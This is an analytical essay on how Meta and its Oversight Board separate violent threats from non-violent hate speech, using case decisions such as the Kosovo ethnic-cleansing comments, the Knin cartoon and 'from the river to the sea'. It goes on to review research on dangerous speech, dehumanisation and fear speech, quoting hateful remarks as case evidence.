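In June 2025, a Facebook user posted a photo of the national library being built in Pristina, Kosovo, and an argument broke out in the comments. One user praised a "good ethnic cleanse, as Milošević started", referring to the former Serbian president. When the person they were arguing with objected, the user replied that Milošević had been too soft and that a "full ethnic cleanse" was the only way. A third comment predicted the return of a Serbian Kosovo. The other person reported all three comments, but Meta left them up. Meta later removed all three as threats of high-severity violence against Albanians, according to the Oversight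 Board's *Comments Calling for Ethnic Cleaning* (2025).

In both the Romani and Kosovo cases, users wanted an ethnic group gone, Meta missed it, and a question from the Board was enough to make Meta reverse its decision. But "ethnic cleansing" is something people do to others, and naming Milošević gives readers a historical example to follow, whereas "should not exist" describes a result without saying how anyone would bring it about. If the Romani comment had said that the Nazis were too soft on Romani people, it would have matched the second Kosovo comment almost exactly, and Meta would presumably have called it a threat.

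This ranks posts by how clearly they point to a method rather than by how extreme their aim is. Wanting a world without Romani people is, if anything, more extreme than wanting a Kosovo without Albanians. The ranking makes sense if a violence rule is meant to stop people from encouraging particular acts. It makes less sense as a measure of hatred, and Romani readers have little reason to find the comment about them milder.

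The third Kosovo comment is the hardest of the set to classify. The user wrote that "we'll get back to Serbian Kosovo and Metohia sooner or later", that NATO "wouldn't always be there for you", and that the other person was a disgrace to civilisation. The user also used an ethnic slur for Albanians. Read alone, the comment is a territorial claim, a prediction about NATO and some abuse. The slur could make it non-violent hate speech, but the user doesn't say how Kosovo would become Serbian again.

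The user had already explained that in the previous comment, saying that a full ethnic cleanse was the only way. Anyone who has read that comment will take "get back to Serbian Kosovo" as shorthand for the same plan, and the line about NATO as a warning that the people now protecting Albanians will leave. Meta decided that this comment referred to past violence against Albanians and that the user's earlier threat made the reference a threat too. It also used the later comments to interpret the first one. Meta's specialist teams reached these conclusions by reading the whole conversation, which its ordinary reviewers had not done.

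### Violence that a post only hints at

Meta used to be less willing to count expulsion as violence. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted a re-edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper. In the cartoon, rats overrun the city of Knin because they want a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave then leads them into a tractor, the tractor disappears, and everyone lives happily ever after.

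The video in the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) never mentions Serbs, but Croatian viewers would almost certainly recognize them from its references to Knin, tractors and Čavoglave. Knin was the capital of a self-declared Serb republic during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly involved executions and disappearances of Serb civilians, and some of the Serbs who fled left on tractors. Čavoglave is linked with an anti-Serb song from the war. According to the Board's decision, the video had 380,000 views and 397 user reports. Croatian-speaking reviewers made about 40 decisions on it and found no violation each time.

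After the Board chose the case, Meta reversed its position and removed the video for breaking the spirit of the hate speech policy, because it read the letter of the policy as covering only groups that a post named. It later decided that the letter covered implied groups too. But Meta never agreed that the video was a threat. It told the Board that "exclusion or expulsion without violence" is not a violent threat, and that the video would have needed a more overt link to the forcible displacement of Serbs.

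The Board considered the tractor to be that link. The tractor refers to an actual flight from an army, whereas a magic flute might stand for a peaceful departure. The Board added that forcing people out is itself an act of violence and that a metaphor can convey a threat as well as a plain statement can. It found that the video broke both the hate speech policy and the violence policy.

The Board's finding of hate speech is well supported, since showing Serbs as rats is dehumanising regardless of what happens to the rats in the video. Its case for a threat is weaker. The video celebrates an expulsion that had already happened, and the Board had to infer that its makers also wanted the remaining Serbs gone. That inference may be right, given the rising number of attacks on Serbs in Croatia that the Board cites. But the Board also wrote that it did not expect the post to cause imminent harm,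 and it justified removal by arguing that a company may use a lower standard than a criminal court. The threat was easier to establish in the Kosovo case, because the user demanded that somebody finish the job.

A recording of real violence can be just as ambiguous. In April 2023 a user posted a video of a Hindu procession in Sambalpur, in the Indian state of Odisha, with only the town's name as a caption. In the video, a person on a balcony throws a stone, and the crowd throws stones back amid shouts of "maro maro" ("hit" or "beat"). Hindus and Muslims were fighting in the town, and one person died. Meta removed the post and every identical copy of the video, even those with captions condemning the crowd.

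In the Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023), all the members agreed that the video post should be removed, but they disagreed about why. The majority called it a credible call for violence because the riots were still going on. A minority called it a depiction of incitement that should be removed because other people were sharing similar videos to stir up attacks and nothing in the caption suggested reporting or condemnation. They therefore also disagreed about copies of the video. The majority accepted removing all of them as long as the measure was temporary, while the minority thought Meta should not delete copies posted to warn others.

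Three posts from the 2024 UK riots fall on both sides of the line between violent and non-violent hate speech. The riots began after a teenager killed three girls in Southport and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Meta's automated systems left all three posts up, and no human reviewed them until the Oversight Board selected them.

The first post urged people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" were living. Meta removed it after human review. The case was difficult only because the user had threatened buildings rather than people. Meta's internal guidance counts a call to burn down a place as a threat if people could die, and does not require moderators to check whether anyone is inside. Its public rules did not make this clear, so the Board asked Meta to add it.

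The second post showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the caption "Here we go again", the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough", and a time and place to gather in Newcastle. Meta left it up because it found neither a threat nor a target, but the Board found both. Organisers had used the hashtag for earlier riots, the picture presented Muslims as the target, and "again" could only mean more of what had been happening all week. Each element could be innocent alone, and the Board suspected that reviewers were following a checklist that required at least one element to break the rules by itself.

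The third post showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, running after a crying toddler in front of the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben. The post contained no call for an attack, so the question was whether it accused Muslims in general of violent crime. Meta argued that it referred only to the man or men falsely blamed for the Southport attack. The Board pointed out that the picture had the wrong city, number of attackers and victim, and that the plane had nothing to do with Southport. It ruled that the post was hateful conduct.

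By that classification, the third post was non-violent hate speech. But when the Board assessed the likelihood of harm, it wrote that each of the three posts called for or encouraged violence against Muslims and immigrants. It apparently considered an accusation against a whole religion, made during a riot, to be a kind of encouragement. That is plausible, but if circumstances can turn any accusation into encouragement, the two policies no longer cover different kinds of speech.

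### Encouraging a group to kill itself

Posts that wish suicide on a group are hard to classify as violent or non-violent, because the speaker wants people dead but asks nobody to attack them. In April 2023 a Polish user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with the words "Curtains that hang themselves" and, above them, "spring cleaning" followed by a heart. The user's profile included the statement "I am a transphobe". Eleven people reported the post. Human reviewers saw only a few of the reports and appeals, which were sent to them as possible breaches of the suicide rule, and found no violation.

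Meta later told the Oversight Board that the reviewers had applied its guidance strictly. Under that guidance, a flag shown without people represents an idea, and Meta allows attacks on ideas. Meta changed its mind because of the verb. It reasoned that ideas cannot hang themselves, so the curtains had to represent transgender people and the joke had to be about their suicide rate. Meta then removed the post as violent speech against a protected group and as encouragement of suicide.

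The Board agreed with this reading and overturned the original decision on 16 January 2024, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024). The Board also treated "spring cleaning" as support for the group's death, since the Polish phrase can mean getting rid of unwanted people. Experts it consulted did not think that curtains were a recurring code for transgender people, so a list of known coded phrases would not have helped. A reviewer had to work out the joke from the flag, the verb and the profile.

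Meta classed the post, a joke hoping for a group's suicide, as violent speech under the rules in force when the user wrote it. Its current rules list such hopes under Hateful Conduct. The joke would now fall in that category unless a reviewer found a further threat in it, but the danger to a suicidal reader would be the same.

### A slogan with several meanings

"From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel and the territories it occupies. Hamas, the Palestinian group that led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, put the phrase in its 2017 charter. Palestinians and their supporters had already used it for decades, and many use it to call for equal rights, a single shared state or an end to the occupation. Israel's Likud party included its own version in its 1977 platform, writing that there would be only Israeli sovereignty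 between the sea and the Jordan.

The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) deals with three items from November 2023:

- a comment with the phrase as a hashtag, beside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag;
- a picture of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, which had about 8 million views and 951 reports;
- a Canadian community group's statement of solidarity with Palestinians of all faiths.

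Meta left all three up, and the Board unanimously agreed. None of them contained a threat, a call to exclude anyone or praise for Hamas.

Board members disagreed about the next post, which contained little besides the phrase. The majority held that a phrase with so many meanings is not by itself a call for violence or exclusion. If a user adds "by any means necessary", tells Jews to "go back to Poland" or attaches a picture of a paraglider (a reference to how some of the October attackers arrived), Meta can remove the post because of the addition. The majority rejected banning the phrase, presuming that posts containing it should be removed, and using it as a signal to send posts for review.

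A minority thought the October attack had ended the slogan's ambiguity, and that Meta should instead presume a post containing it glorified Hamas unless there were clear signs that the user did not endorse the group or the attack. Meta would then remove such posts under its policy on dangerous organisations, without having to decide whether the slogan was a threat or hate speech.

The minority has a point about what Jewish readers may hear, but its members would still have left up the watermelon picture, whose only other words were "Palestine will be free". If those words are enough to show innocence, the minority's presumption would affect fewer posts than it first appears, at least when careful human reviewers apply it. Automated systems might apply it to more. Researchers working for the Board counted 82,082 English uses of the phrase on large public Facebook pages, groups and accounts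 in roughly six months after the attack, up from 1,400 in the six months before. They found no explicit calls for the death of Jewish people among the posts, though Meta may already have removed any that existed. Given these findings, a presumption of guilt would probably silence many more protesters than Hamas supporters, so the majority's rule seems better.

Courts have also found the phrase hard to judge. An administrative court in Münster, Germany, held that the phrase alone could not be read as incitement because it has several meanings. A higher court in another German state declined to suspend a ban on using it at a demonstration, citing an Interior Ministry order that linked it to Hamas.

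### Violence urged in war

In March 2022 Meta decided to allow some posts that plainly called for violence. *Facebook allows war posts urging violence against Russian invaders* (Vengattil and Culliford, 2022) reported, based on internal emails, that users in some countries could call for violence against Russians and Russian soldiers in the context of the invasion of Ukraine. According to Silicon UK, Meta said it would be wrong to stop Ukrainians from "expressing their resistance and fury".

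The emails, which Dawn quotes at length, suspended the Tier 1 ban on violent speech against Russian soldiers, other than prisoners of war, and against "Russians" when the context was clearly the invasion. The allowance covered twelve countries, including Russia. Moderators were also to leave up calls for the deaths of Vladimir Putin and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, unless the post had other targets or two signs of credibility, such as a place and a method.

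Meta's allowance had a sensible basis. Soldiers in an invading army belong to a nationality, so a rule against violent speech about nationalities also covered them, and "death to the Russian invaders" counted as hate speech. Meta explained that users were writing "Russian soldiers" to mean the Russian military. But this reasoning didn't support the second part of the allowance, which covered "death to Russians" in posts that mentioned the invasion. A user who wrote that might have meant the army or every Russian. Meta's spokesperson said the company still would not allow credible calls for violence against Russian civilians, which left unclear how it would treat calls that didn't seem credible.

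The allowance lasted three days in this form. Russia opened a criminal case against Meta, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told employees that the company was narrowing the guidance. Fortune (2022) reported that the allowance now applied only in Ukraine and only to speech about the invasion, and that it never covered calls for violence against Russians in general. Clegg also ruled out calls to assassinate a head of state, and a spokesperson told CNN that this ban applied worldwide (ABC 17 News, *Meta says it doesn't allow calls for assassinating heads of state*). Four months later, a reviewer removed the cartoon of Khamenei.

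An exception of this kind has to specify whom users may target and where it applies, and Meta had trouble with both. The exclusion of prisoners of war held up best because it rested on the clear principle that a prisoner is no longer fighting. The wider permission to target "Russians" had no such principle, and Meta withdrew it first. Secrecy made things worse, because users learned of the change from leaked emails. Brooking (2022), in *Meta Meets the Reality of War*, observed that public distrust of Western platforms let people portray the policy in the most sinister way possible. In the Khamenei case, the Oversight Board later asked Meta to announce every such large-scale allowance, say how long it would last and give notice when it expired. With that information, Ukrainians would have known what they could post, though Moscow would still have objected.

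### One sentence, four changes

Small changes of wording can change which policy applies to a post. "This town would be better without [GROUP]", where [GROUP] is a religious minority, is a call for exclusion under Meta's current rules and breaks Tier 2 of Hateful Conduct, because it closely resembles "a world without" the group. Each row below changes the end of that sentence.

| New wording | Rule that applies | What decides it |
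|---|---|---|
| "...without [GROUP]'s religion." | Usually none | The target is a belief. Meta removes the post only if it is likely to contribute to imminent harm to believers. |
| "...if every [GROUP] were dead." | Hateful Conduct, Tier 1 | The user hopes for death but gives no killer or method. |
| "...if we burned down every [GROUP] home." | Violence and Incitement | The user supplies both. Meta doesn't need to know whether anyone is at home. |
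| "...if [GROUP] had another 1962." | Violence and Incitement, but only with a context signal | In this invented town, a mob massacred [GROUP] in 1962. A moderator needs local knowledge to recognise the threat. |

The last version is a coded threat. It may be the most frightening of the four to someone whose grandparents died in 1962, but a moderator is more likely to leave it up than the other two versions that target people. To treat it as violent speech, even a moderator who knows about the massacre needs grounds to think the post could lead to imminent violence. Without those grounds, the moderator could still remove the post under Hateful Conduct as a hope for death or a call for exclusion, but that would record a call for a massacre as non-violent hate speech.

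### More context or clearer rules?

A reviewer who saw the comment before the third Kosovo comment would have known what the user meant, and showing reviewers the rest of a thread would not be difficult. But there needs to be a limit on how much of a user's history reviewers consider. Meta used earlier remarks in one conversation to interpret a later one, and in the Polish case it used a profile. If a call for ethnic cleansing could affect how reviewers interpreted everything a user wrote for years afterwards, people would have ordinary political posts removed because of who they were.

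The Knin reviewers probably understood the context. They spoke Croatian, and it is hard to believe that so many of them failed to recognise Operation Storm. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy without judging intent, and they seem to have thought this required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. A clearer rule would have helped. The Board asked Meta to state in its hate speech policy that implied references to a group count. Meta instead added a general line about ambiguous language to the introduction of its rules, and in 2025 it was still missing comments that targeted Albanians without naming them plainly.

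Clear wording doesn't guarantee the right result either. When the Polish user posted the curtains, Meta's public rules expressly banned admitting to intolerance, but "I am a transphobe" stayed on the profile until the Board took the case. No rule will cover every use of a word, as Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, said about a reclaimed slur in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

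In the same interview, Carozza said that, as a general principle, the Board draws the line where speech is a direct and likely cause of physical harm. In 2022, however, the Board ordered the removal of the Knin cartoon while saying that it expected no imminent harm. People who accept the principle can still disagree about how likely the harm must be and how soon it must follow.

Neither reform would settle the remaining disagreements. Meta's policy staff knew about the riots when they looked at the giant man and still saw no threat. The Board's members all knew the same history of "From the river to the sea" and agreed about all three posts, but they disagreed about whether Meta should presume the worst of an ambiguous slogan. That depends on whether it is worse to silence a protester or to leave up a coded endorsement of a massacre. Meta could write either presumption into its rules, and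 moderators would be more consistent, but people who wanted the other presumption would still think the rulings were wrong.

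## Whether speech without a call to violence leads to violence

Platforms treat explicit calls for violence as the worst hate speech partly because they expect those calls to lead to the most violence. That assumption is reasonable but hard to test. A call to kill leads to violence only if somebody is willing to act on it, and speech that never mentions killing may make people willing.

Explicit calls to violence could also be the most dangerous posts individually without causing the most attacks overall. Suppose a call to kill [GROUP] is fifty times as likely to set off an attack as a post comparing [GROUP] to vermin, but users write two hundred vermin posts for every call. The vermin posts then cause four times as many attacks. A moderator who can review only one post should still choose the call, but removing only calls would fail to prevent most of the attacks.

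These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To find them, researchers would have to show calls for violence to one group and purely degrading speech to another, then count the attacks each group committed. Since they can't do that, they have studied either attitudes, through surveys and experiments, or real attacks, without control over what people heard.

### What makes speech dangerous

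Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as any expression that can make its audience more likely to condone or join in violence against another group. The speaker doesn't have to call for violence or even want it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is planning an attack, which could make violence against that group look like self-defence. Someone may spread such a rumour only because they are frightened.

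The Dangerous Speech Project judges how dangerous a message is by its content and four other things: the speaker, the audience, the context and the medium. An influential speaker adds to the danger, as does an audience that already fears the group, a recent history of violence, or a medium that people trust. Messages of this kind also tend to share certain features, which the project calls hallmarks. Its practical guide, *Dangerous Speech*, lists five, illustrated here with invented examples:

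- **Dehumanisation:** "[GROUP] are rats."
- **Accusation in a mirror**, which means accusing the other side of planning the violence that one's own side may commit: "[GROUP] are getting ready to slaughter us."
- **Threat to the group's integrity or purity:** "[GROUP] are poisoning our nation's blood."
- **Claims of attacks on women and girls:** "[GROUP] men are hunting our daughters."
- **Questioning loyalty within the speaker's own group:** "Anyone who hides a [GROUP] family is a traitor."

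None of these examples calls for violence. The last may not count as hate speech, because it attacks the speaker's own people rather than [GROUP]. During a massacre, though, it could determine whether a neighbour shelters someone from [GROUP].

The framework is similar to the Rabat test for criminal incitement, but it leaves out intent, because a rumour can be just as dangerous when the person repeating it believes it. It can also rank posts very differently from a platform's rules. A teenager who types "kill all [GROUP]" after losing an online game breaks almost every platform's rules but probably endangers nobody. If a respected elder says on local radio that [GROUP] have been buying machetes, people could be killed by the next morning, even though the statement may not break any platform's rules.

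The framework is much better at explaining how speech could lead to violence than at predicting when it will. *Countering hate speech* (2021) notes that hateful messages affect people differently depending on their existing views, and that moral, cultural, political and legal restraints can stop hatred from turning into violence. The framework doesn't assign weights to its five elements. The hallmarks also come largely from speech that preceded known atrocities. Testing how well they predict violence would require counting how often people talk this way without violence following, which is probably very often, since politicians regularly call their opponents traitors.

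### Dehumanisation and willingness to harm

Dehumanisation is the hallmark that researchers have studied most. The usual theory is that people have inhibitions about hurting other humans, which weaken when they stop seeing the victims as fully human. If so, saying "[GROUP] are rats" could prepare people for a massacre without calling for one.

Platforms regulate dehumanising speech, but most of the research measures dehumanisation itself, which is seeing a group as less than human. A study can find that people with this view of a group are more willing to harm it, but that does not show that any post gave them the view.

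*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) argues that the effect of dehumanization on violence depends on the perpetrator's motive. Instrumental violence is harm done for some other gain, such as money. Moral violence is harm done because the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. A person taking revenge wants the victim to feel pain and understand why, which requires seeing the victim as human.

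Five experiments tested American participants recruited online. In the first, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of using them (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −0.39). The perceived humanity of murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (−0.01). Similarly, in a second survey, participants who saw Iraqi civilians as less human were more accepting of drone strikes that killed them, but there was no such link for strikes on terrorists.

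To test cause and effect, the third experiment had 363 people imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some participants read about John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". Others read only about "a man". On a seven-point scale, willingness to do it for the money averaged 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the anonymous man. For the punishment, the description made almost no difference (4.13 for John and 4.04 for the anonymous man). The theory predicts that the description matters more for money than for punishment, but a direct test of that difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086).

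If the theory is right, comparing [GROUP] to rats does little to rouse a mob that believes it is avenging a murder, and more to stop everyone else from objecting. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy for Jews, rather than fuelled Nazi officials' hatred. People who think they are delivering justice respond to accusations, such as the false rumour behind the 2024 UK riots.

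However, none of the participants read any hate speech, violent or non-violent. Leaving out a man's name and personality is very different from calling him a rat. The third experiment can show only that people are more willing to hurt someone for profit when they know less about him as a person.

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, studied dehumanisation in the form of open denial that a group is fully human. Researchers usually measure this by showing participants a picture of human evolution, from a creature on all fours to an upright person, and asking where the group belongs. The study pooled earlier results covering 128,022 people. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. In a model that included both, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence and dislike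 added almost nothing. The link was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had violated moral norms, whereas Rai and colleagues would expect no link for these targets.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define dehumanisation. Rai and colleagues measured whether people recognised a mind in the victim, but a Ukrainian can know that Russian soldiers make plans and feel pain and still rate them as less than human.

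The pooled comparison was a somewhat weak test of dislike, because most of the earlier studies had measured it only as coldness towards a group. Prejudiced attitudes correlated at 0.33 with support for violence, nearly as strongly as dehumanisation did. The team therefore surveyed another 3,773 people in seven samples: Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. These surveys also measured hatred, disgust, contempt and beliefs about the group's immorality. Dehumanisation still predicted support for extreme violence in every sample, though the effect was much weaker among Hindus than among Ukrainians.

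In a final experiment with 753 Americans, Landry and colleagues showed some participants a news article and video testimony about Russian soldiers who regretted the invasion of Ukraine. These participants then dehumanised Russian soldiers less than a control group did, disliked them less, and were less supportive of war crimes against them. In the team's statistical analysis, reduced dehumanisation accounted for more of the drop in support for war crimes than any measure of dislike did. The team acknowledges that this kind of analysis can't prove which attitude changed first.

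This is good evidence that people who regard a group as subhuman are more willing to endorse killing its members. But the studies measured support for violence, and many people support violence they would never commit. Participants also didn't read any hate speech, violent or non-violent, so the studies don't directly measure its effects. The experiment showed them humanising material, and an insult on Facebook may not have the opposite effect, or one as large.

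### Does an animal slur have to mean what it says?

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that people who call a group rats usually believe it. Nazi propagandists also called Jews criminals and traitors, which rats can't be. Perpetrators humiliate their victims and make them watch one another die, which would be pointless if the perpetrators saw them as vermin. Comparing a group to an animal isn't always an insult, since American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Seeming less than human doesn't always put someone in danger either, since people care for babies and pets.

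Over proposes instead that an animal slur is a very efficient insult. Calling a group "the enemy" presents it as a threat, while calling it lice also makes it sound contagious and low in status. Comparing a group to cockroaches can even imply that it should be exterminated. She thinks such speech does harm by making people despise and fear a group, which words such as "rapist" and "traitor" can also do.

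Several psychologists replied that Over had exaggerated the theory of dehumanization. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, point out that no researcher claims perpetrators see their victims as identical to animals, and that people can think of someone as both a criminal and partly bestial. But the three concede that the field has often assumed, without testing it, that recognising that someone has a human-like mind is enough to make people care about them. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, were harsher, calling the theory she criticised an "unrecognizable straw man".

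Landry and colleagues later asked survey participants who had given the other group a low rating for humanity whether they meant it literally. Of 1,180 such people, 59% said they did and 41% said they were expressing some other attitude. The literal group was also more supportive of violence, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly people disliked the target. Some respondents may have chosen the literal answer out of anger, but the result still makes it difficult to treat all such talk as metaphor.

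A platform needs to know how words affect readers, regardless of what the speaker believes. The most relevant experiments are in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023). In the first, 208 people in the UK read unfavourable or neutral quotations about two invented political parties. The researchers added words such as "rats", "snakes" and "cockroaches" to the quotations about one party. Participants endorsed more harm to that party. They also attributed more unpleasant qualities to its members, but didn't see them as lacking uniquely human qualities, which is what Over's account predicts.

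The quotations degraded people without calling for violence, so the experiment tested something close to non-violent hate speech. It had no version with a call for violence, so it can't show which kind is worse. The "harm" it measured was also mild. Participants said whether they would sign a petition to dissolve the party or attend a protest against it, and how far they would restrict its funding and its use of social media. These are acceptable ways to oppose a political party. The experiment shows that a few animal names can turn readers against a group they had never heard of, but it doesn't show that this leads to violence.

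If Over is right, rules that single out animal comparisons are too narrow to prevent violence, because accusations may be just as likely to lead to it. Since January 2025, Meta has allowed users to say that a protected group "murder people". Landry and colleagues' view would justify special attention to animal comparisons only if reading them makes people dehumanise the group. Enock and Over found no sign of this using invented parties and a short list of quotations, but years of hearing such comparisons about a real minority might have a different effect.

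### Propaganda, radio and Facebook

Studies of real violence avoid some of these problems because they measure killings or arson attacks instead of ratings on a scale. But real propaganda usually combines insults with calls for violence.

*Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) examines how Nazi propaganda described Jews between 1927 and 1945. It counts terms for mental states in 57,011 words about Jews, taken from 140 items in an archive of English translations. Some terms concerned experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and others agency, such as "plan" and "think". In the years before July 1941, which the paper treats as the start of the Holocaust, experience terms became less common in the passages about Jews but more common in other passages from the same items. After July 1941, agency terms became more common in the passages about Jews, especially words connected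 with planning and malice.

This fits the idea that propagandists first denied that Jews could suffer and then presented them as cunning enemies. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps were worst before the Holocaust. One person selected all the passages. The researchers call their results suggestive, which seems right.

The study doesn't separate violent from non-violent speech. Words about death also became more common before the Holocaust, so even if the propaganda did influence Germans, nobody could tell from these counts whether the denial of feeling or the talk of death was responsible. The study can show how the regime's language changed, which is useful evidence about propagandists, but it provides little evidence about their readers.

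*Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* describes the sociologist Aliza Luft's argument that dehumanising language may also follow violence, because it helps perpetrators justify what they have done and live with their guilt. Finding such language around an atrocity therefore isn't enough to show that it was a cause. The language can still be harmful, since people who have justified one killing may find the next easier.

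Research on Rwanda has come closer to establishing cause. In 1994 the radio station RTLM encouraged attacks on the Tutsi minority during a genocide by Hutu extremists. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott could compare reception with the number of people whom the authorities later prosecuted in each village. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, possibly because listeners drew in people who had never heard the station.

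The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined what RTLM broadcast, where its signal reached and when violence began, and he interviewed perpetrators. The station's reach was limited, and many of its most inflammatory broadcasts came after the killing had started. The men he interviewed mostly said that local leaders and neighbours had recruited them face to face. Straus concluded that radio had some effect, but only in combination with the wider violence.

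The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. If radio explains 10% of participation, other causes explain the remaining 90%, and recruitment by neighbours would help explain why the effect spread beyond the area the signal reached. Neither study separates calls to kill from other hate speech. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, warned listeners that Tutsis were coming to kill them, and urged people to act, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate measures the combined effect. Straus's timeline is a little more helpful, because explicit calls that came after the killing had begun can't have started it, though they may have spread or prolonged it.

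The closest equivalent for social media is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), in which Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz tracked posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right German party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in otherwise similar towns. A shocking news story could cause both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz also examined major internet and Facebook outages. During the outages, the extra attacks in towns with heavy Facebook use largely disappeared, which is hard to explain if the news alone was responsible.

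Müller and Schwarz counted posts that mentioned refugees, whether or not the posts threatened anyone. Most posts on a political party's page are presumably complaints, accusations and news links, so the study is weak evidence that speech without a call to violence can contribute to attacks. However, a small number of violent posts or comments could account for most of the effect, and nobody knows what the attackers had read.

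This research doesn't show whether explicit calls to violence are more likely than other hate speech to cause an attack. It still makes sense to review explicit calls first, because they are urgent and removing them takes down little legitimate speech, but that doesn't mean all other hate speech is safe.

### Fear speech

Some of the most worrying posts are fear speech, which can make readers afraid of a group without insulting it or calling for violence. One example is the claim that [GROUP] are buying up land to drive everyone else out. Fear speech overlaps with Benesch's hallmarks, particularly accusation in a mirror, but it can sound like ordinary news or concern for one's family.

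*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), by Punyajoy Saha and colleagues, studied messages about Muslims in thousands of public WhatsApp groups devoted to Indian politics. Fear speech messages used real or invented events to suggest that Muslims were a danger to the reader, often without abusive language, and tended to spread faster than other messages. *On the Rise of Fear Speech in Online Social Media* (2023), by Saha and another team, compared about 400,000 fear speech posts with more than 700,000 hate speech posts on Gab, a lightly moderated network. People who posted a lot of fear speech had more followers than people who posted a lot of hate speech, and were better at reaching users who posted neither.

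These studies show who sees fear speech and who sees hate speech, but they don't separate violent from non-violent hate speech or measure attacks. Abuse puts off many people who don't already share the writer's views, while a warning gives them a reason to pass it on. On Benesch's account, that makes fear speech dangerous even when each message is mild, because large-scale violence needs the consent of people who don't think of themselves as bigots.

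A platform can't simply ban fear speech, though. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) argues that fear speech is a broader category than hate speech and need not target a protected group. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving use fear too. Even when the subject is a protected group, a post saying that armed [GROUP] men are gathering at the bridge may be a lie meant to start a riot or an accurate warning that saves lives. A moderator has to find out whether it is true, perhaps within minutes and in a town nobody from the company has ever visited. Hate speech rules were not designed for this task, which is different from recognising an insult.

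### Harm to the people under attack

The case for rules on non-violent hate speech rests partly on harms other than violence. The Dangerous Speech Project distinguishes direct harm, which a person suffers by reading an attack on their own group, from indirect harm, which happens when the attack persuades someone else. Direct harm includes hurt feelings and damage to self-respect or dignity.

There is some evidence that hateful speech can distress people who read it, even when nobody attacks them. Koustuv Saha, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and Munmun De Choudhury, in *Prevalence and Psychological Effects of Hateful Speech in Online College Communities* (2019), analysed Reddit forums for 174 colleges. Users exposed to hateful comments expressed more stress in their later posts than comparable users who had not been exposed, although some were affected much more than others. The researchers identified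 hateful comments by their vocabulary, so this doesn't show whether threats upset people more than insults.

Another direct harm is silencing, which Meta still gives as a reason for its rules. A threat will probably silence people faster than an insult, but insults are much more common. If readers come to despise [GROUP], employers may also turn down its members for jobs and landlords may refuse to rent to them, without thinking of this as violence.

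Direct and indirect harm can call for different remedies. A slur sent to a member of [GROUP] may hurt her without persuading anyone, and blocking the sender will at least stop the next one. A false rumour about [GROUP] in a private chat among their neighbours may never reach her, so she may have no chance to block it, and the people who can see it may not want to report it.

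## How annotators label the two kinds

Researchers who need to separate threats from insults hire annotators to read and label each post. A list of hateful words, such as the one used in the study of college forums, can't reliably separate them because the same slur can appear in either. Classifiers learn from the annotators' labels, so any confusion about which posts are violent affects how the software classifies new ones.

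### From rule to label

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe how they labelled 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab for a competition in detecting sexism. They first wrote guidelines with definitions, examples and notes on edge cases. Annotators then decided whether each comment was sexist and, if it was, put it in one of four categories. The first covered threats, plans to harm and incitement. The second, derogation, covered open insults and dehumanising comparisons. The third, animosity, covered subtle sexism, and the fourth, "prejudiced discussion", covered comments that deny or justify the mistreatment of women.

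The team recruited 19 women who had passed a test of 200 comments, and three of them labelled each comment. If the three disagreed on whether it was sexist, an expert decided. An expert decided the category only if all three chose different ones, so a comment that two annotators read as a threat and one as an insult was labelled a threat. Kirk and colleagues also released the individual labels, which let other researchers recover the third opinion, but a classifier trained on the final labels does not use it.

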